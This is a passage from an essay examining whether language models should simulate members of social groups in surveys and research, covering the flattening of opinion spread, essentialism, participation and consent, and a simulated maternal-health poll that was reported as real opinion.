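| After further preference training on survey answers | 0.76 | 0.33 | 57.9% |

Most of the spread disappeared when the model learned to follow instructions from example answers, before preference training began, and general preference training then restored a little of it. This fits the cross-entropy calculation, since the model trained only to predict text showed no flattening, but it doesn't fit the idea that preference training causes all the flattening. Skobelev and colleagues review other work in which the stage that reduces variety differs between model families. The model trained only to predict text varied more than real people do, and its average error was larger than that of any later version, though its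 overall distribution of answers was slightly closer to the real one.

The loss was also uneven. After the last stage, the simulated Nigerians retained only 11% of the spread among real Nigerians, while an ideal guesser would retain 31% on average. The profiles are therefore not the only cause of the loss.

Raising the temperature did not help. In the model trained on survey answers, raising it from 0 to 1 changed 3.7% of the answers and increased the overall spread from 0.50 to 0.51, so the probabilities behind those answers must already have been very one-sided. When Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.4, it produced nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's. Although a low temperature can remove variety that training has preserved, raising the temperature can't reliably restore variety lost in training.

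One survey question asks whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, on a scale where 1 means never. The model trained on survey answers chose 1 for all 1,544 respondents, while the average among real Kenyans was 3.44. An organisation that used these simulated Kenyans to plan work against domestic violence would wrongly conclude that nobody in Kenya thinks wife-beating is ever justified. Some people will still think the flattening is an improvement on this question, because few would want an assistant to argue for the other answers.

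Developers can reduce flattening. Skobelev and colleagues trained four small models on real survey answers, using the standard cross-entropy loss. At the start, three of them produced matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as real respondents did. With enough data, all four came close to the human rate. This is compatible with Ziaei's finding that survey training reduced the spread of answers, because Ziaei used a preference method and took the most likely answer each time. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained models on more than 40 datasets, many of them chosen because people's answers differ. This often brought the models' answers closer to real distributions than text prediction alone had. Flattening is therefore a common result of current training and use, contrary to Wang and colleagues' claim that it is inherent. But this kind of training requires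 real people's answers, which do not exist for a group that no one has surveyed.

### What the prompt takes for granted

The charge of essentialism concerns the prompt, so better training would not answer it. Someone who writes "speak from the perspective of a woman" assumes that women share a perspective and that being a woman explains what the speaker says. Wang and colleagues think any identity prompt carries this assumption. To judge whether they are right, we need to know what is wrong with essentialism.

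The political theorist Anne Phillips (2010), in *What's wrong with essentialism?*, distinguishes four practices that are called essentialism. The first is attributing a characteristic to everyone in a category, as in "women are caring". People who talk this way usually allow for exceptions, but they still turn a tendency into a rule. The second goes further and makes the category the explanation, so that a woman is said to be caring because she is a woman, and not because her society expects it of girls. The third is treating a group as a single actor with one mind, as when people ask what "the working class" wants. The fourth is policing membership, as when people tell someone who likes opera that he isn't really working class.

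Persona prompts can involve all four, and the last is easy to miss. Under the strict definition of steerable pluralism, a simulated Republican who disapproves of Trump's performance counts as an error. A developer who scores the model this way is in effect deciding that Republicans who disapprove of his performance aren't really Republicans.

Not every statement about a group is essentialist. "69% of Republicans approved of the president's performance in April 2026" is a statistical generalisation, which describes how common an opinion was at one time without giving a cause. "Republicans approve because that is the kind of people they are" is a claim about their nature, and it is hard to reconcile with how far their approval had fallen since early 2025. Phillips gives an example from psychology in which men outscored women on a mathematics test after the experimenters said the test had a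 gender bias. When the experimenters called the same test neutral, there was no significant difference. The gap in the first group's scores was real, but it would have been wrong to explain it by the nature of women.

Phillips concludes that overgeneralising is a matter of degree, since nobody can analyse a society without generalising about it. She quotes the philosopher Uma Narayan, who asks people to examine whether a generalisation is accurate and whether it is politically useful or risky. By this standard, using a prompt to estimate how women's answers are distributed may be acceptable. A prompt that presents womanhood as the reason for each answer is much harder to defend, even if the answers are accurate.

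It is also often unclear who belongs to a culture and what the culture contains. In *Undoing the 'package picture' of cultures* (reprinted 2004), Narayan objects to picturing cultures as packages with sharp edges and distinctive contents. An Indian feminist may agree with a Western feminist more than with conservative members of her own culture. Those with social power also tend to decide which practices count as part of the culture. Narayan reports that people in Sierra Leone gave up nearly all the elaborate rites that once preceded female circumcision because they lacked time and money, while the cutting itself still counted as preserving tradition. A model told to answer "as a member of" such a culture may repeat the version that its dominant members prefer. More text by insiders would not fix this, because the dominant members are insiders too.

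An identity label in a prompt can influence how people think even if whoever typed it doesn't believe in essences. In *That's All You Really Are*, the philosophers Carolina Flores and Elisabeth Camp treat identity labels as frames, meaning words, slogans or pictures that guide what people notice, how they explain it and how they react. The slogan "Boys will be boys" conveys almost no information, yet it inclines people to see aggression as playfulness. Similarly, people may hear a request for a raise as assertive from a man and aggressive from a woman, even if they reject the stereotype.

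On this account, a reader who knows that an opinion on immigration comes from "a person with impaired vision" will tend to look for ways the impairment shaped it. Flores and Camp did not study readers of simulated answers, so this is a conjecture about persona prompts. It suggests that an answer's label, and not only its content, could cause the harm.

### Black women and the category "women"

Intersectionality is the idea that people who belong to several groups can have experiences that an account of any one group leaves out. Suppose a company wants to know how women see its promotion system, and asks a model to answer as a woman. Phillips, again quoting Narayan, describes a habit of presenting the problems of privileged women, most often White, Western and middle-class, as the standard "women's issues". If the training text reflects this habit, the simulated woman will describe those problems.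 The company could also ask the model to answer as "a Black person", but it may then describe what happens to Black men. Even together, the two answers could miss some of the obstacles that Black women face.

Naming a combination of identities, such as race and gender, does not solve this problem and can produce a more specific stereotype. When Wang and colleagues prompted models to speak as a Black woman, GPT-4 produced openings such as "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey", while the prompt for a White man produced "Hey buddy". Black women also differ by age, class and religion, so a longer list of labels would still flatten differences within a smaller group.

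### How far the replies succeed

Defenders of persona prompts can point out that surveys also sort people by group, and that if this were enough to make a method essentialist, most social science would be essentialist. Phillips discusses a well-known case from the anthropologist Gerd Baumann's study of Southall in London, where both politicians and residents divided the population into Sikhs, Hindus, Muslims, African Caribbeans and whites. Yet many older people identified more with a region such as Gujarat or with a particular Caribbean island, and some younger ones were forming an "Asian" identity that cut across religions. *Finding our role* (2026) argues that scholars who describe language should reject essentialist assumptions in their own work.

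The reply is correct but incomplete, because the two methods use group labels differently. A survey records a person's group and answer separately. If Hindus and Sikhs answer alike, the survey shows that the distinction doesn't matter for that question. In a simulation, the label helps produce the answer, so a difference between simulated Hindus and simulated Sikhs may show only that the model responds differently to the two words. Simulated answers therefore can't prove a researcher's categories wrong unless the researcher also has answers from real people.

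Phillips also borrows a way of grouping people that requires fewer assumptions about them, the philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea of a series. A series is a set of people affected by the same social structures, whether or not they share an outlook or think of themselves as a group. A prompt about the obstacles a wheelchair user would meet at a particular station treats wheelchair users as a series, while a prompt for the wheelchair user's view of immigration treats them as sharing an outlook. This distinction seems a useful guide, although Alison Stone, in *Essentialism and anti-essentialism in feminist philosophy* (2004), objects that Young's account still assumes something common to all women's lives.

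A different reply is that members of a group use identity labels themselves, to find friends, explain their lives and organise politically. In *Labeling*, the linguist McConnell-Ginet (2020) compares identity groups to sports teams and their fans, which people create and sustain largely through labels and other social processes but which are still real. It would be odd to forbid a model to use a word that millions of people proudly apply to themselves.

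But it matters who applies the label. Camp and Flores, in *Playing with Labels*, blame the harm on rigidly labelling other people, and defend playful self-labelling, which can give people more control over how others see them. Someone who says "as a Deaf woman" in one conversation can leave it out of the next, or redefine it. When a model simulates a Deaf woman, a user or developer has assigned the label, and it governs every answer she gives. This defence therefore works best for a user who tells the model her own identity and asks for advice that takes it into account, and gives little support to simulating invented members of a group. A group's own use of a description also doesn't make it accurate. Narayan recalls that British colonists called Indian culture "spiritual" to suggest that Indians were unready to govern themselves, and that many Indian nationalists then adopted the description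 with pride.

The most promising reply is to use richer profiles, so that the model relies less on the demographic label. If a profile describes a woman who runs a pharmacy, left her church at thirty and looks after her father, the model can base her opinion of health policy on these facts instead of on the word "woman". The label may be unnecessary when the purpose is only to get varied reactions to a product. Wang and colleagues found that short invented biographies, with details such as a cat named George, usually produced more variety than demographic labels did.

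It is unclear how much detail is enough. Ziaei's profiles included religion, trust in strangers and attitudes to tradition, and the simulated Nigerians were still nearly identical. Interviews work better. Ziaei cites work by Park and colleagues in which models given the transcript of a two-hour interview matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. But this accuracy doesn't show that the label no longer affects the answers. A researcher could check by deleting the words for race and sex from each profile and running the questions again. If the answers hardly changed, the presupposition would have little effect. If they changed a good deal, the model would still be treating the identity as a reason for the opinion, however long the biography. Using interviews also requires researchers to find and question the people they had hoped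 to simulate instead.

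## The objection that a simulated voice replaces consent and participation

Some critics would object to a simulated voice even if it were accurate, because the people it represents had no part in producing its answers. If a model told to answer as a Deaf woman gave the answers Deaf women give, in the same proportions, complaints about misportrayal and flattening would no longer apply, but this objection would. A town council might learn from such a model that 62% of its Deaf residents would accept a cut in interpreting services, and the figure might be right. But the residents would not know that anyone had raised the question, and none of them could refuse to answer it, ask why the council was cutting interpreters instead of something else, or persuade the others to change their minds.

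These critics object to substitution, which means using synthetic respondents in place of people, as opposed to alongside them.

### Proposals to replace participants

In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) reviewed sixteen proposals for replacing human participants with language models, of which thirteen were papers or technical reports and three were commercial products. Fourteen cited the speed or scale of research as a reason, eight cited cost, eight mentioned making data more diverse, and six mentioned sparing participants from harm. The reviewers judged that ten proposals favoured substitution, five were mixed and one was critical.

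These counts are weak evidence of what researchers in general think. Agnew and colleagues started from eight proposals that had attracted attention and followed the citations. They left out works that discussed substitution without trying it, and so probably excluded many critics. The sample also includes quite different activities. One proposal was to have a model label text, for about a thirtieth of what it costs to hire people online. A model can do that without claiming any identity. Others suggested simulating women, racial minorities or "vulnerable populations". Agnew and colleagues find this use the most troubling, because researchers have a long history of excluding and exploiting these groups. For example, a team that failed to recruit any Black women could simulate some and describe its data as diverse.

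In their review, Agnew and colleagues distinguish practical from intrinsic obstacles to substituting models for people. The practical obstacles are that models invent facts, keep the attitudes of the period their training data comes from, handle minority opinions badly, and have no reaction times or facial expressions to measure. They accept that developers may overcome all of these, but argue that substitution would still conflict with three values they call representation, inclusion and understanding.

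### What participants lose

Representation, in their sense, means finding out what people need and think, and presenting it where others make decisions. It also has to respond to the people represented. A model contains traces of what people once wrote, but those people cannot instruct it. Even if a developer updated the model every day to follow their opinions, it would not be answerable to them.

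Including people in a study means sharing power with them. They can withhold information, drop out, complain or resist. If they think the study is unethical, they can go to a regulator or a journalist, which Agnew and colleagues say a model will not do.

Many studies of real people give them little power, though. Someone who ticks boxes in an online survey doesn't choose the questions and may never see the results. Agnew and colleagues use the planning theorist Sherry Arnstein's standard, that genuine participation must redistribute power, and few surveys meet it. Replacing a ten-minute survey with a simulation therefore takes less power from people than replacing a project in which disabled people decide what gets built. But even survey respondents can stop a survey if enough of them refuse to take part, and they can't stop a simulation that way.

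A researcher's understanding of participants depends on her ability to imagine being in their place. Agnew and colleagues illustrate this with a researcher who asks people to compare two website designs on a seven-point scale. An alien appears in the laboratory, nudges the mouse and registers a two. The response looks like any other, but the researcher has no grounds for treating it as a preference. She can interpret a human's two because she knows what it is like to prefer one thing to another. A model trained on human writing is less foreign than the alien, but Agnew and colleagues doubt that anyone can imagine being in its place.

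If we assume the simulation is perfectly accurate, this argument is weaker than the one from inclusion. If the alien's clicks had matched the human average for a thousand earlier designs, the researcher would have good reason to use the next click as a prediction even without shared understanding, just as a doctor can rely on a thermometer. She would still need real people to establish the match, and she wouldn't learn why they preferred one design. A lack of shared understanding therefore limits what she can learn from a simulation, but inclusion matters regardless of how much she learns.

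### Who authorised the voice, and who can correct it

Long before language models existed, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished standing for people, as a portrait stands for its sitter, from acting for them, as a lawyer acts for a client. Agnew and colleagues quote her definition of representation as acting in people's interest "in a manner responsive to them". A persona prompt aims at likeness. A perfect likeness of Deaf women would stand for them very well, but resembling them wouldn't authorize it to act for them.

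In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged, and by what criteria. She accepts that it sometimes is, since speaking only for oneself can mean abandoning those who need an ally. But she wants speakers to examine why they wish to speak, take responsibility for what they say, and consider what effect their words will have where they are heard. When a model speaks, those duties have to fall on whoever runs the prompt and uses the answers.

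*Speaking for Others* (Salkin, 2024) is the most useful account for this purpose because it covers representatives whom nobody elected. Its examples range from Martin Luther King Jr. to a neighbour who complains about the street at a council meeting. The neighbour may intend to speak only for herself, but if the council treats her complaint as coming from everyone on the street, she becomes their informal representative.

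On this account, the audience makes someone a representative. Salkin lists four ways it can do so: attributing a person's statements to the group, treating the person as a credible source about it, relying on the person's testimony to learn what its members want, and inviting the person to stand in for them. This can happen without the group's agreement or the speaker's knowledge. Salkin has people and organisations in mind, so a model is not strictly an informal representative. But an official can treat a page of simulated answers in most of these ways, so a page that is only an exercise for a student can become representation when an official reads it.

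Salkin doesn't condemn unauthorised representatives, because some groups have no others. In parts of the United States, people on sex-offender registers may not live near schools or parks, and few elected politicians will risk defending them. The documentary maker Louis Theroux brought the views of some sex offenders to the public by interviewing them in the Californian hospital where they were detained. Defenders of simulation could make a similar argument. If a committee discusses undocumented workers without hearing from any, a simulated worker might at least raise interests that the committee would otherwise overlook.

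However, Salkin holds that someone who informally represents an oppressed or marginalised group must consult its members, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent. Theroux at least spoke to the people he portrayed. A simulated worker can't ask real workers whether it portrayed them accurately, so the committee or the firm that made the simulation would have to ask them.

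Authorisation matters most when a representative gives something up on a group's behalf. In a speech in Atlanta in 1895, the Black educator Booker T. Washington promised white southerners that Black people would be patient, and he called agitation for social equality folly. W. E. B. Du Bois publicly attacked these concessions. For Salkin, an unauthorised representative has no power to make concessions for the group, even if the audience believes otherwise. Suppose a property company asks simulated tenants whether they would accept a sum of money to leave their building, and the answer is yes. The real tenants still have not agreed to leave, even if all of them would have.

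Salkin also gives audiences a test for when to treat someone as speaking for a group. It must be reasonable to believe that the person knows enough, and the person must be willing and either have the group's authorisation or be someone who would get it. There must also be no unanswered presumption against the person speaking for the group. She admits that these conditions are hard for people to meet. A perfectly accurate model would meet the knowledge condition, but willingness has no clear meaning for a model. A group might well approve of a model that helped it, but the audience would have to ask the group to find out, and could then usually ask its original question too.

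One of the dangers Salkin describes is displacement, in which a representative takes a place that a member of the group could have filled. Her example is the singer Bono, who has campaigned on HIV and AIDS in Africa. The journalist George Monbiot complained that because world leaders see Bono as the representative of the poor, they do not invite the poor to speak. A simulated voice is much cheaper than a celebrity advocate and always available. If a committee consults a simulated undocumented worker when it would never have invited a real one, the simulation displaces nobody that day, but it gives the committee an excuse not to invite one next time.

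A persona prompt also seems to offer membership of the group, which Bono could not. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge defended representatives who share their constituents' identity, but only under certain conditions, chiefly where a group had reason to distrust outsiders or where its interests were so new to politics that nobody had worked out what they required. A representative who belongs to the group can then draw on her own experience, and she will usually have to live with the result. A model that writes "I, as a Muslim woman" borrows the trust that membership earns, but it has no such experience, and no law will ever affect it as a Muslim woman.

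Salkin allows that outsiders are sometimes the better choice to speak for a group, for instance when speaking publicly would expose members to serious harm, as it perhaps would for undocumented workers. A model could help these workers by delivering a message they had written or approved, as a communication aid does for its user. If the model made up the message, the workers would be safe from exposure but would have had no say in it.

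### Nineteen researchers interview a model

In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) asked 19 researchers with experience of interviewing people to interview a model. Each brought a transcript from a recent study, wrote a prompt describing a similar participant, and spent 30 to 45 minutes questioning GPT-4-turbo as it played that role. The researchers wrote 44 such prompts in all and compared the model's answers with what real people had told them.

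Most of the researchers were sceptical at first and then surprised. Henri (the names are pseudonyms) had studied older adults, and the model's answers included a complaint he had heard from them, that they had no say over routines in care homes. Nadia found that the answers matched her results well and contained no glaring errors. She began to wonder about her own study, because she had recruited through social media and had probably missed the same people as the model's training data.

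The researchers became less impressed as they asked more questions, and Kapania and colleagues group their concerns into six limitations. First, the answers lacked palpability, the particular people, places and events that make an account feel like real experience. An artist had told Esme that his creative process started with mushrooms or cannabis, and she doubted she could get a model to tell her that. Second, it was unclear whose view the model was giving. Elliot's simulated worker praised workplace software for benefits that managers believe in but workers often don't experience. Third, the answers erased communities' own perspectives. When Cameron described a student admitted to an elite university as a low-income Latina, the answers focused on what her community lacked. Without those details, the model described a student with plenty of resources and a supportive family.

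These three limitations concern the quality of the answers, which may be better in models newer than GPT-4-turbo. The other three depend less on the model. Simulation gives researchers too much control, because they choose whom to talk to and can rerun a prompt until the answer suits them. It may also delegitimise interviewing by making it seem that a computer can do the same work faster. Yue, who works with Deaf people, feared that it would damage the trust of communities already wary of researchers.

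The remaining limitation is that simulation removes participants' consent and agency. Daria had assumed that ride-hailing apps gave drivers very little information, until some drivers said they got all they needed. The model tended to accept the assumptions in a question. A developer could train it to dispute them, but the researcher could delete its objection and run the prompt again. A driver who objects can also warn other drivers not to take part.

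Real people can also keep things to themselves. One of Sophia's participants plainly knew more about a practice among gig workers than he wanted to say, and she let him stay silent. A model has no such reluctance. Kapania and colleagues worry that it might reveal tactics that workers discussed on a web forum and never meant researchers to see. A more accurate model would make this problem worse, because it would be more likely to reveal what the man had chosen not to tell Sophia.

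Some participants also want to be heard. Nico's students, unhappy with remote teaching during the pandemic, treated the interviews as a chance to say so. A simulation could have produced the same complaints without giving them that chance.

This evidence is limited because the 19 researchers were mostly academics who volunteered, and simulation threatens a method they have built careers on. They also described what drivers, students and Deaf people would lose, but Kapania and colleagues did not ask those people. By Salkin's account, a reader who relies on the study to learn what drivers want is treating the researchers as the drivers' informal representatives.

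### A majority that nobody voiced

In March 2026, the American news site Axios published an interview with Olivia Walton, a philanthropist launching a campaign to reduce deaths in pregnancy and childbirth. The article, *Olivia Walton* (2026), reported new findings that "a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses". The findings came from Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), which put trust in physicians at 52.6% and in nurses at 52.1%. Aaru, a start-up, had produced these figures by simulating thousands of people from demographic and behavioural data, without putting questions to any real people.

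Heartland Forward, the non-profit organisation behind the campaign, disclosed the method in a way that most readers would miss. In its press release, it announced that Americans were "united on maternal health" and had given "a clear national mandate" (Heartland Forward, 2026). In a note near the end, it said that Aaru had used "simulation-based polling" while "surveying general-population adults", which sounds as if Aaru had questioned adults.

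The results include reports of experience and expressions of concern, which only people can give. According to the poll, nearly 60% of respondents "report" that they or someone close to them had complications in pregnancy or childbirth. In the press release, "respondents" became "Americans". Hospital records might support a similar figure, but a simulated respondent has never been pregnant and knows no one who has. The poll also lists 51.1% of Black respondents and 28.8% of White respondents as extremely concerned about maternal mortality. A legislator who read this would think that Black Americans had expressed their concern.

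Axios later added a note that Aaru was an AI simulation research firm, but kept the claim about "a majority of people". Twelve days after the interview, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026) repeated the simulated finding that 88% of Americans recognised the problem as serious, again without mentioning a simulation.

The campaign's broad message may well have been right. In July, the campaign commissioned a survey of 1,001 registered voters, with a margin of error of three percentage points. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that 77% said maternal health in America needed to improve, and that 13 of 15 proposed policies had at least 80% support. The survey's questions differed from the simulation's, so we can't use it to measure the simulation's accuracy, but it does suggest that reform is popular.

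The March claims would still have been wrong if every figure had been correct, because a mandate is an authorisation and nobody gave one. Even the July survey is a weak mandate, since a campaign paid for it and wrote or approved the questions. But the voters it surveyed did express a view, and some changed it. After they heard facts about maternal deaths, the share of Republican women who said that maternal health needed to improve rose by 21 percentage points.

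Three organizations shared responsibility for the March claims. Aaru produced the figures, Heartland Forward called them a mandate, and Axios published them. No one in the simulated population could complain to any of them. A nurse in Tennessee might disagree with the results for her state, but she couldn't show that the poll had misreported her answer, because she hadn't given one.

Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht discuss the episode in The Straits Times' *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling*. They argue that public opinion is valuable only as a summary of what actual people believe, and that polls exist to gather current opinion, not to predict it. They admit that ordinary polls also involve modelling. When a New York Times journalist gave five pollsters the same raw data in 2016, their results spanned five points, although all five were working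 from what real voters had said.

Some recent polls combine real and simulated respondents. According to Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*, the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to 373 real respondents, so simulated people made up nearly a quarter of the sample. The agents were used alongside people, but their answers still count towards a result that readers take to be the public's opinion. 50+1 (2026), which collects polls, has decided to exclude synthetic ones.

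Political campaigns have also begun to use simulations. Key (2026) reports in *It's kind of like magic* that Aaru boasts that clients use its technology to select candidates for office. James He, whose own company sells simulated people, told Key that anyone who wants to be effective in a democracy should speak to real people.

### Novelists, historians and statisticians

People often portray one another without permission. A novelist who invents a Muslim grandmother has not asked Muslim grandmothers for their consent, and a group that size has no means of giving it. Requiring consent would rule out most novels, so the lack of it can't be enough to condemn a simulated voice. Kapania and colleagues also object that the people who wrote the training text never agreed to its use. This objection is serious, but it applies equally when a model writes a recipe in its default voice.

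The objection from participation doesn't usually apply to a novel, because readers know the author made up the characters, nobody sets policy by what the characters want, and the author is named and can be criticised. But on Salkin's account, if a parliamentary committee invites the novelist to explain what Muslim grandmothers need, it makes her their representative. The grandmothers may then fairly ask why the committee didn't invite one of them.

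Historians write about people who can neither consent nor take part. A historian who reconstructs a medieval peasant's opinions does not exclude any peasant from the discussion, but she does owe her readers evidence, such as court records, that other historians can check. A language model that simulates a peasant without citing evidence fails to meet that standard, which is a separate problem from replacing someone's participation.

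Statisticians are the hardest case for the objection, since they regularly describe people they never questioned. The July survey reached 1,001 voters and described the whole electorate. In return, professional codes normally require pollsters to disclose their sponsors and methods, as Research Live's *Insights Association calls for vigilance after fake US polls* explains. Election forecasters may question nobody, relying on past results and the state of the economy. Few people think this wrongs the voters, because the forecast is honestly labeled as a forecast and the election still takes place.

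Predicting what people would say is objectionable when they are entitled to a say and the prediction takes its place, as it would if a government cancelled an election and relied on a forecast instead. The political scientist James Bisbee made a broader objection when he told Mother Jones that there is "something first-order wrong" about studying humans with a simulated human. But engineers simulate drivers to plan road junctions, and nobody thinks this wrongs the drivers, which counts against the objection in its broadest form.

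### Which uses are representation

By this test, many uses of persona prompts don't count as representation. A user who rehearses a difficult conversation with a simulated relative still has to talk to the real one. Novelists who use personas to draft dialogue, and researchers who use them to check the wording of a survey, aren't speaking on anyone's behalf. The researchers in Kapania and colleagues' study were most willing to accept simulated participants for training students and trying out interview questions, though they disagreed about these uses too. One of them, Jasmine, thought students might learn bad habits, such as not bothering to build rapport.

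The objection mostly doesn't apply to commercial research either. The example in Mother Jones is a drinks company choosing between regular and cherry cola. The company doesn't owe cola drinkers a vote, and it loses its own money if the simulation is wrong. A city deciding whether police should wear body cameras, by contrast, owes its residents a hearing. Products for disabled people fall in between. A firm that designs wheelchair controls using simulated wheelchair users is making a commercial decision, but real users will suffer if the design is bad. Kapania and colleagues apply the principle "nothing about us without us" to such cases, and note that disability scholars have long criticised designers who try to imagine disability by simulating it on themselves.

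A simulation can also stand in for a group when nobody reads a first-person sentence. This happens if a social media company decides which messages to remove by asking simulated Black users what offends them, even if the output is only a column of labels. It also happens when a model describes a group instead of speaking as a member. The council in the opening example could have asked what percentage of Deaf residents would accept the cut, received the same 62%, and cancelled its public meeting, which would have excluded Deaf residents just as completely. The objection is therefore to replacing people's participation, with or without a persona prompt, although first-person answers make it easier to believe that someone has been heard.

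A group could also authorise a model to speak for it. Agnew and colleagues suggest that people should help set the agenda of any project that simulates them, monitor whether the simulation conveys their concerns, and keep the power to object and seek redress. For example, a Deaf association might vote to let a model answer routine questions from the council, on condition that members could correct its answers and switch it off. Deaf residents who had never joined the association could still object if the council treated the model's answers as their views.

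## The position that it depends on purpose and form

Several groups of researchers who discuss persona prompts think that whether a model should speak as a member of a group depends on why someone wants the answer and what form it takes. A Deaf association that authorises a model only on certain conditions takes a similar view of simulated voices. Even Wang and colleagues, who are among the most severe critics, do not condemn every identity prompt. The argument for this position is that misportrayal, flattening and the loss of participation do far more harm in some uses than in others, so a rule that treated a brainstorming exercise like an opinion poll would either forbid a harmless use or permit a harmful one.

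### Four reasons for naming an identity

Wang and colleagues drew on 15 papers to list four reasons for putting an identity in a prompt. The answer may depend on the identity, the identity may be relevant to the answer, the task may be subjective, or the user may want to cover a wider range of answers.

"What is it like to be a woman in American society today?" is a contingent question. If one woman answers that it is exhausting and another that she rarely thinks about it, neither is mistaken, because each answer gets its authority from the woman who gives it. A model could produce either answer word for word, but it would not be anyone's testimony. Contingent questions are therefore the hardest to justify asking a model. Wang and colleagues had found no exact example of anyone doing so when they wrote, though they thought some might appear soon.

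Wang and colleagues call an identity relevant when it influences an answer without determining it, as in a poll on immigration. Researchers can measure the error in simulated answers to such a poll by comparing them with a real survey. But pollsters recruit people from every group because identity affects the answers, so a model that misrepresents the groups will get the poll wrong. Wang and colleagues also put surveys of workplace harassment in this category, which seems too lenient, because a simulated employee has no experience to report when asked "Has a manager ever harassed you?"

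Subjective tasks have something like a right answer, but it depends partly on the reader. Wang and colleagues asked people and models whether messages were toxic, including one in African American English that mocked people who still crave Jordans, a brand of trainers. The choice of persona made little difference on tasks like this, and they detected no misportrayal. They conclude that simulated labels can be acceptable when labelling a dataset by hand would cost too much. But the same finding weakens the case for using personas on these tasks, because a company that wants the perspectives of both Black and White readers gains little if the simulated readers give nearly the same labels.

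Coverage is the easiest reason to defend. A designer might prompt the model with several identities to get a longer list of what could go wrong with an app that lets people rent one another's personalities. She can judge each suggestion on its merits without knowing how many women would raise it, and a bad one wastes only a few minutes. But she probably doesn't need the identities, since invented biographies usually produced more variety. Wang and colleagues also point out that an identity can widen the range of answers only if it affects them in one of the other three ways. Women who have left violent partners, for instance, may foresee dangers in a location-sharing app that other people miss. If the designer wants those answers specifically, Wang and colleagues would judge her prompt by the stricter standard for relevant identities.

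This ranking sorts questions by how much an answer depends on who gives it. It gives less weight to how the answer is used, such as whether a platform deletes posts because of simulated toxicity labels. Wang and colleagues partly allow for this by treating simulations that supplement people more leniently than those that replace them. They also warn that simulated samples, which are easy to enlarge, can inflate statistical power. The margin of error is about ten percentage points in a poll of 100 people and about one point in a poll of 10,000. If a researcher generates 10,000 simulated answers, the smaller margin describes only how consistently the model answers.

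### Limits on what a simulation can show

In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) start from the claim a researcher wants to make. They ask researchers to compare the average and spread of simulated answers with those of real people's answers, and to check more thoroughly when the research question depends on differences between people.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's model of a riot shows why variation within a group can matter more than the group's average. In his example, one person in a crowd of 100 will riot unprompted, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. Each person who joins sets off the next, until the whole crowd is rioting. If everyone instead had the average threshold of about 50 rioters, nobody would start. A simulation that got the average right but flattened the differences between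 people would therefore predict no riot in the first crowd.

If a simulation gets a group's average behaviour right but shows too little variation, Wu and colleagues think researchers can use it to describe broad patterns in the group's behaviour, but not exact proportions or the decisions of individuals. Their example is a game in which players try to guess two thirds of the average guess. GPT-4's guesses peaked at 33, 50 and 66, as people's did, but it chose other numbers much less often. A researcher could therefore report that players favour those three numbers, but not what share of players choose each, and could not treat one simulated player's reasoning as an explanation of why people choose 33. If the average is wrong as well, the simulation may not provide any reliable information about the population.

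*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gives examples of this worse case. When asked how interested they were in politics, 35% of real respondents gave the most common answer, compared with 80% of Gemini's simulated respondents and 89% of GPT-5-mini's. Both models' simulated respondents were also more interested in politics than real ones. When asked whether most people can be trusted, Gemini's were less trusting than real respondents and GPT-5-mini's were more trusting, so a researcher's conclusion would depend on which model she used.

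Researchers often skip the check on spread. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 prominent simulation studies and found that 14 compared their results with some evidence about real behaviour. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the spread, and seven of those found too little of it. Among the studies whose questions depended most on differences between people, four of nine checked both the average and the spread. Wu and colleagues attribute the lack of spread to training that rewards likely text. The cross-entropy calculation undermines that explanation, but their criteria don't depend on the cause.

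### When a party may simulate voters

In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) set conditions for political parties that want to use simulations instead of focus groups, small discussions in which researchers watch voters react to ideas. The conditions concern the group's purpose, the damage a wrong result would do, and how well evidence about real voters supports the simulation.

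| What the party wants | Example | What it needs at least |
|---|---|---|
| To learn how voters form views together | Hearing how people argue about national identity | A human focus group, however low the risk |
| Ideas for internal use | Shortening a list of slogans | A persona prompt or a simulation built on voter data |
| A limited, reversible decision | Drafting answers to common questions | A simulation built on voter data, with people correcting its assumptions |
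| A decision with wide effects | Paid advertising | A simulation that people have corrected, then tests with real voters |

The rule for learning how voters form views is strict because focus groups are good at showing this. People interrupt one another, fall silent and change their minds, and a good researcher notices. Novelli and colleagues cite an experiment in which simulated partisans were told to debate from opposing camps but kept conforming to the model's default social norms.

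Novelli and colleagues illustrate the other rows with an invented campaign that has three messages to test. Simulated swing voters engage most with message A but question its credibility. Real swing voters question its credibility for different reasons and respond more strongly to message B. The party chooses B, simulates an opponent's attacks on its cost, revises it and tries the new version on a live group. The example shows how the rules fit together, but since it is invented, it is no evidence that simulation picks good messages. The campaign also uses live groups for a decision that the rules would let it make with a corrected simulation, so it is more cautious than the rules require.

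A digital twin of a real voter requires a lot of personal data, including political opinions, so a more accurate simulation can also be more intrusive. Novelli and colleagues therefore want stricter safeguards for riskier simulations. They argue that one team should commission a simulation and another should interpret it, because a faction could otherwise rerun it until it got the result it wanted. They also say parties should never present simulated findings to the public as real opinion. However accurate the simulation, they would ban its use for designing attacks by simulating a rival's voters, discouraging targeted groups from voting, or refining disinformation.

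Firms that sell or use simulated people also publish limits, though other material on the same pages fits poorly with those limits. In *Marginal Moments*, about AI personas in the 2024 British election, the polling company Ipsos states that personas add most value in early creative work. It also reports that four of its five personas preferred a candidate from a new party after reading local candidates' statements, a result that would be very surprising among real voters. Synthetic Users' *Why Simulate an Electorate* describes a synthetic electorate as a model of a population, not a measurement of one, but also advertises doing in minutes what takes a polling firm two weeks.

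### Ways to convey a group's views without impersonation

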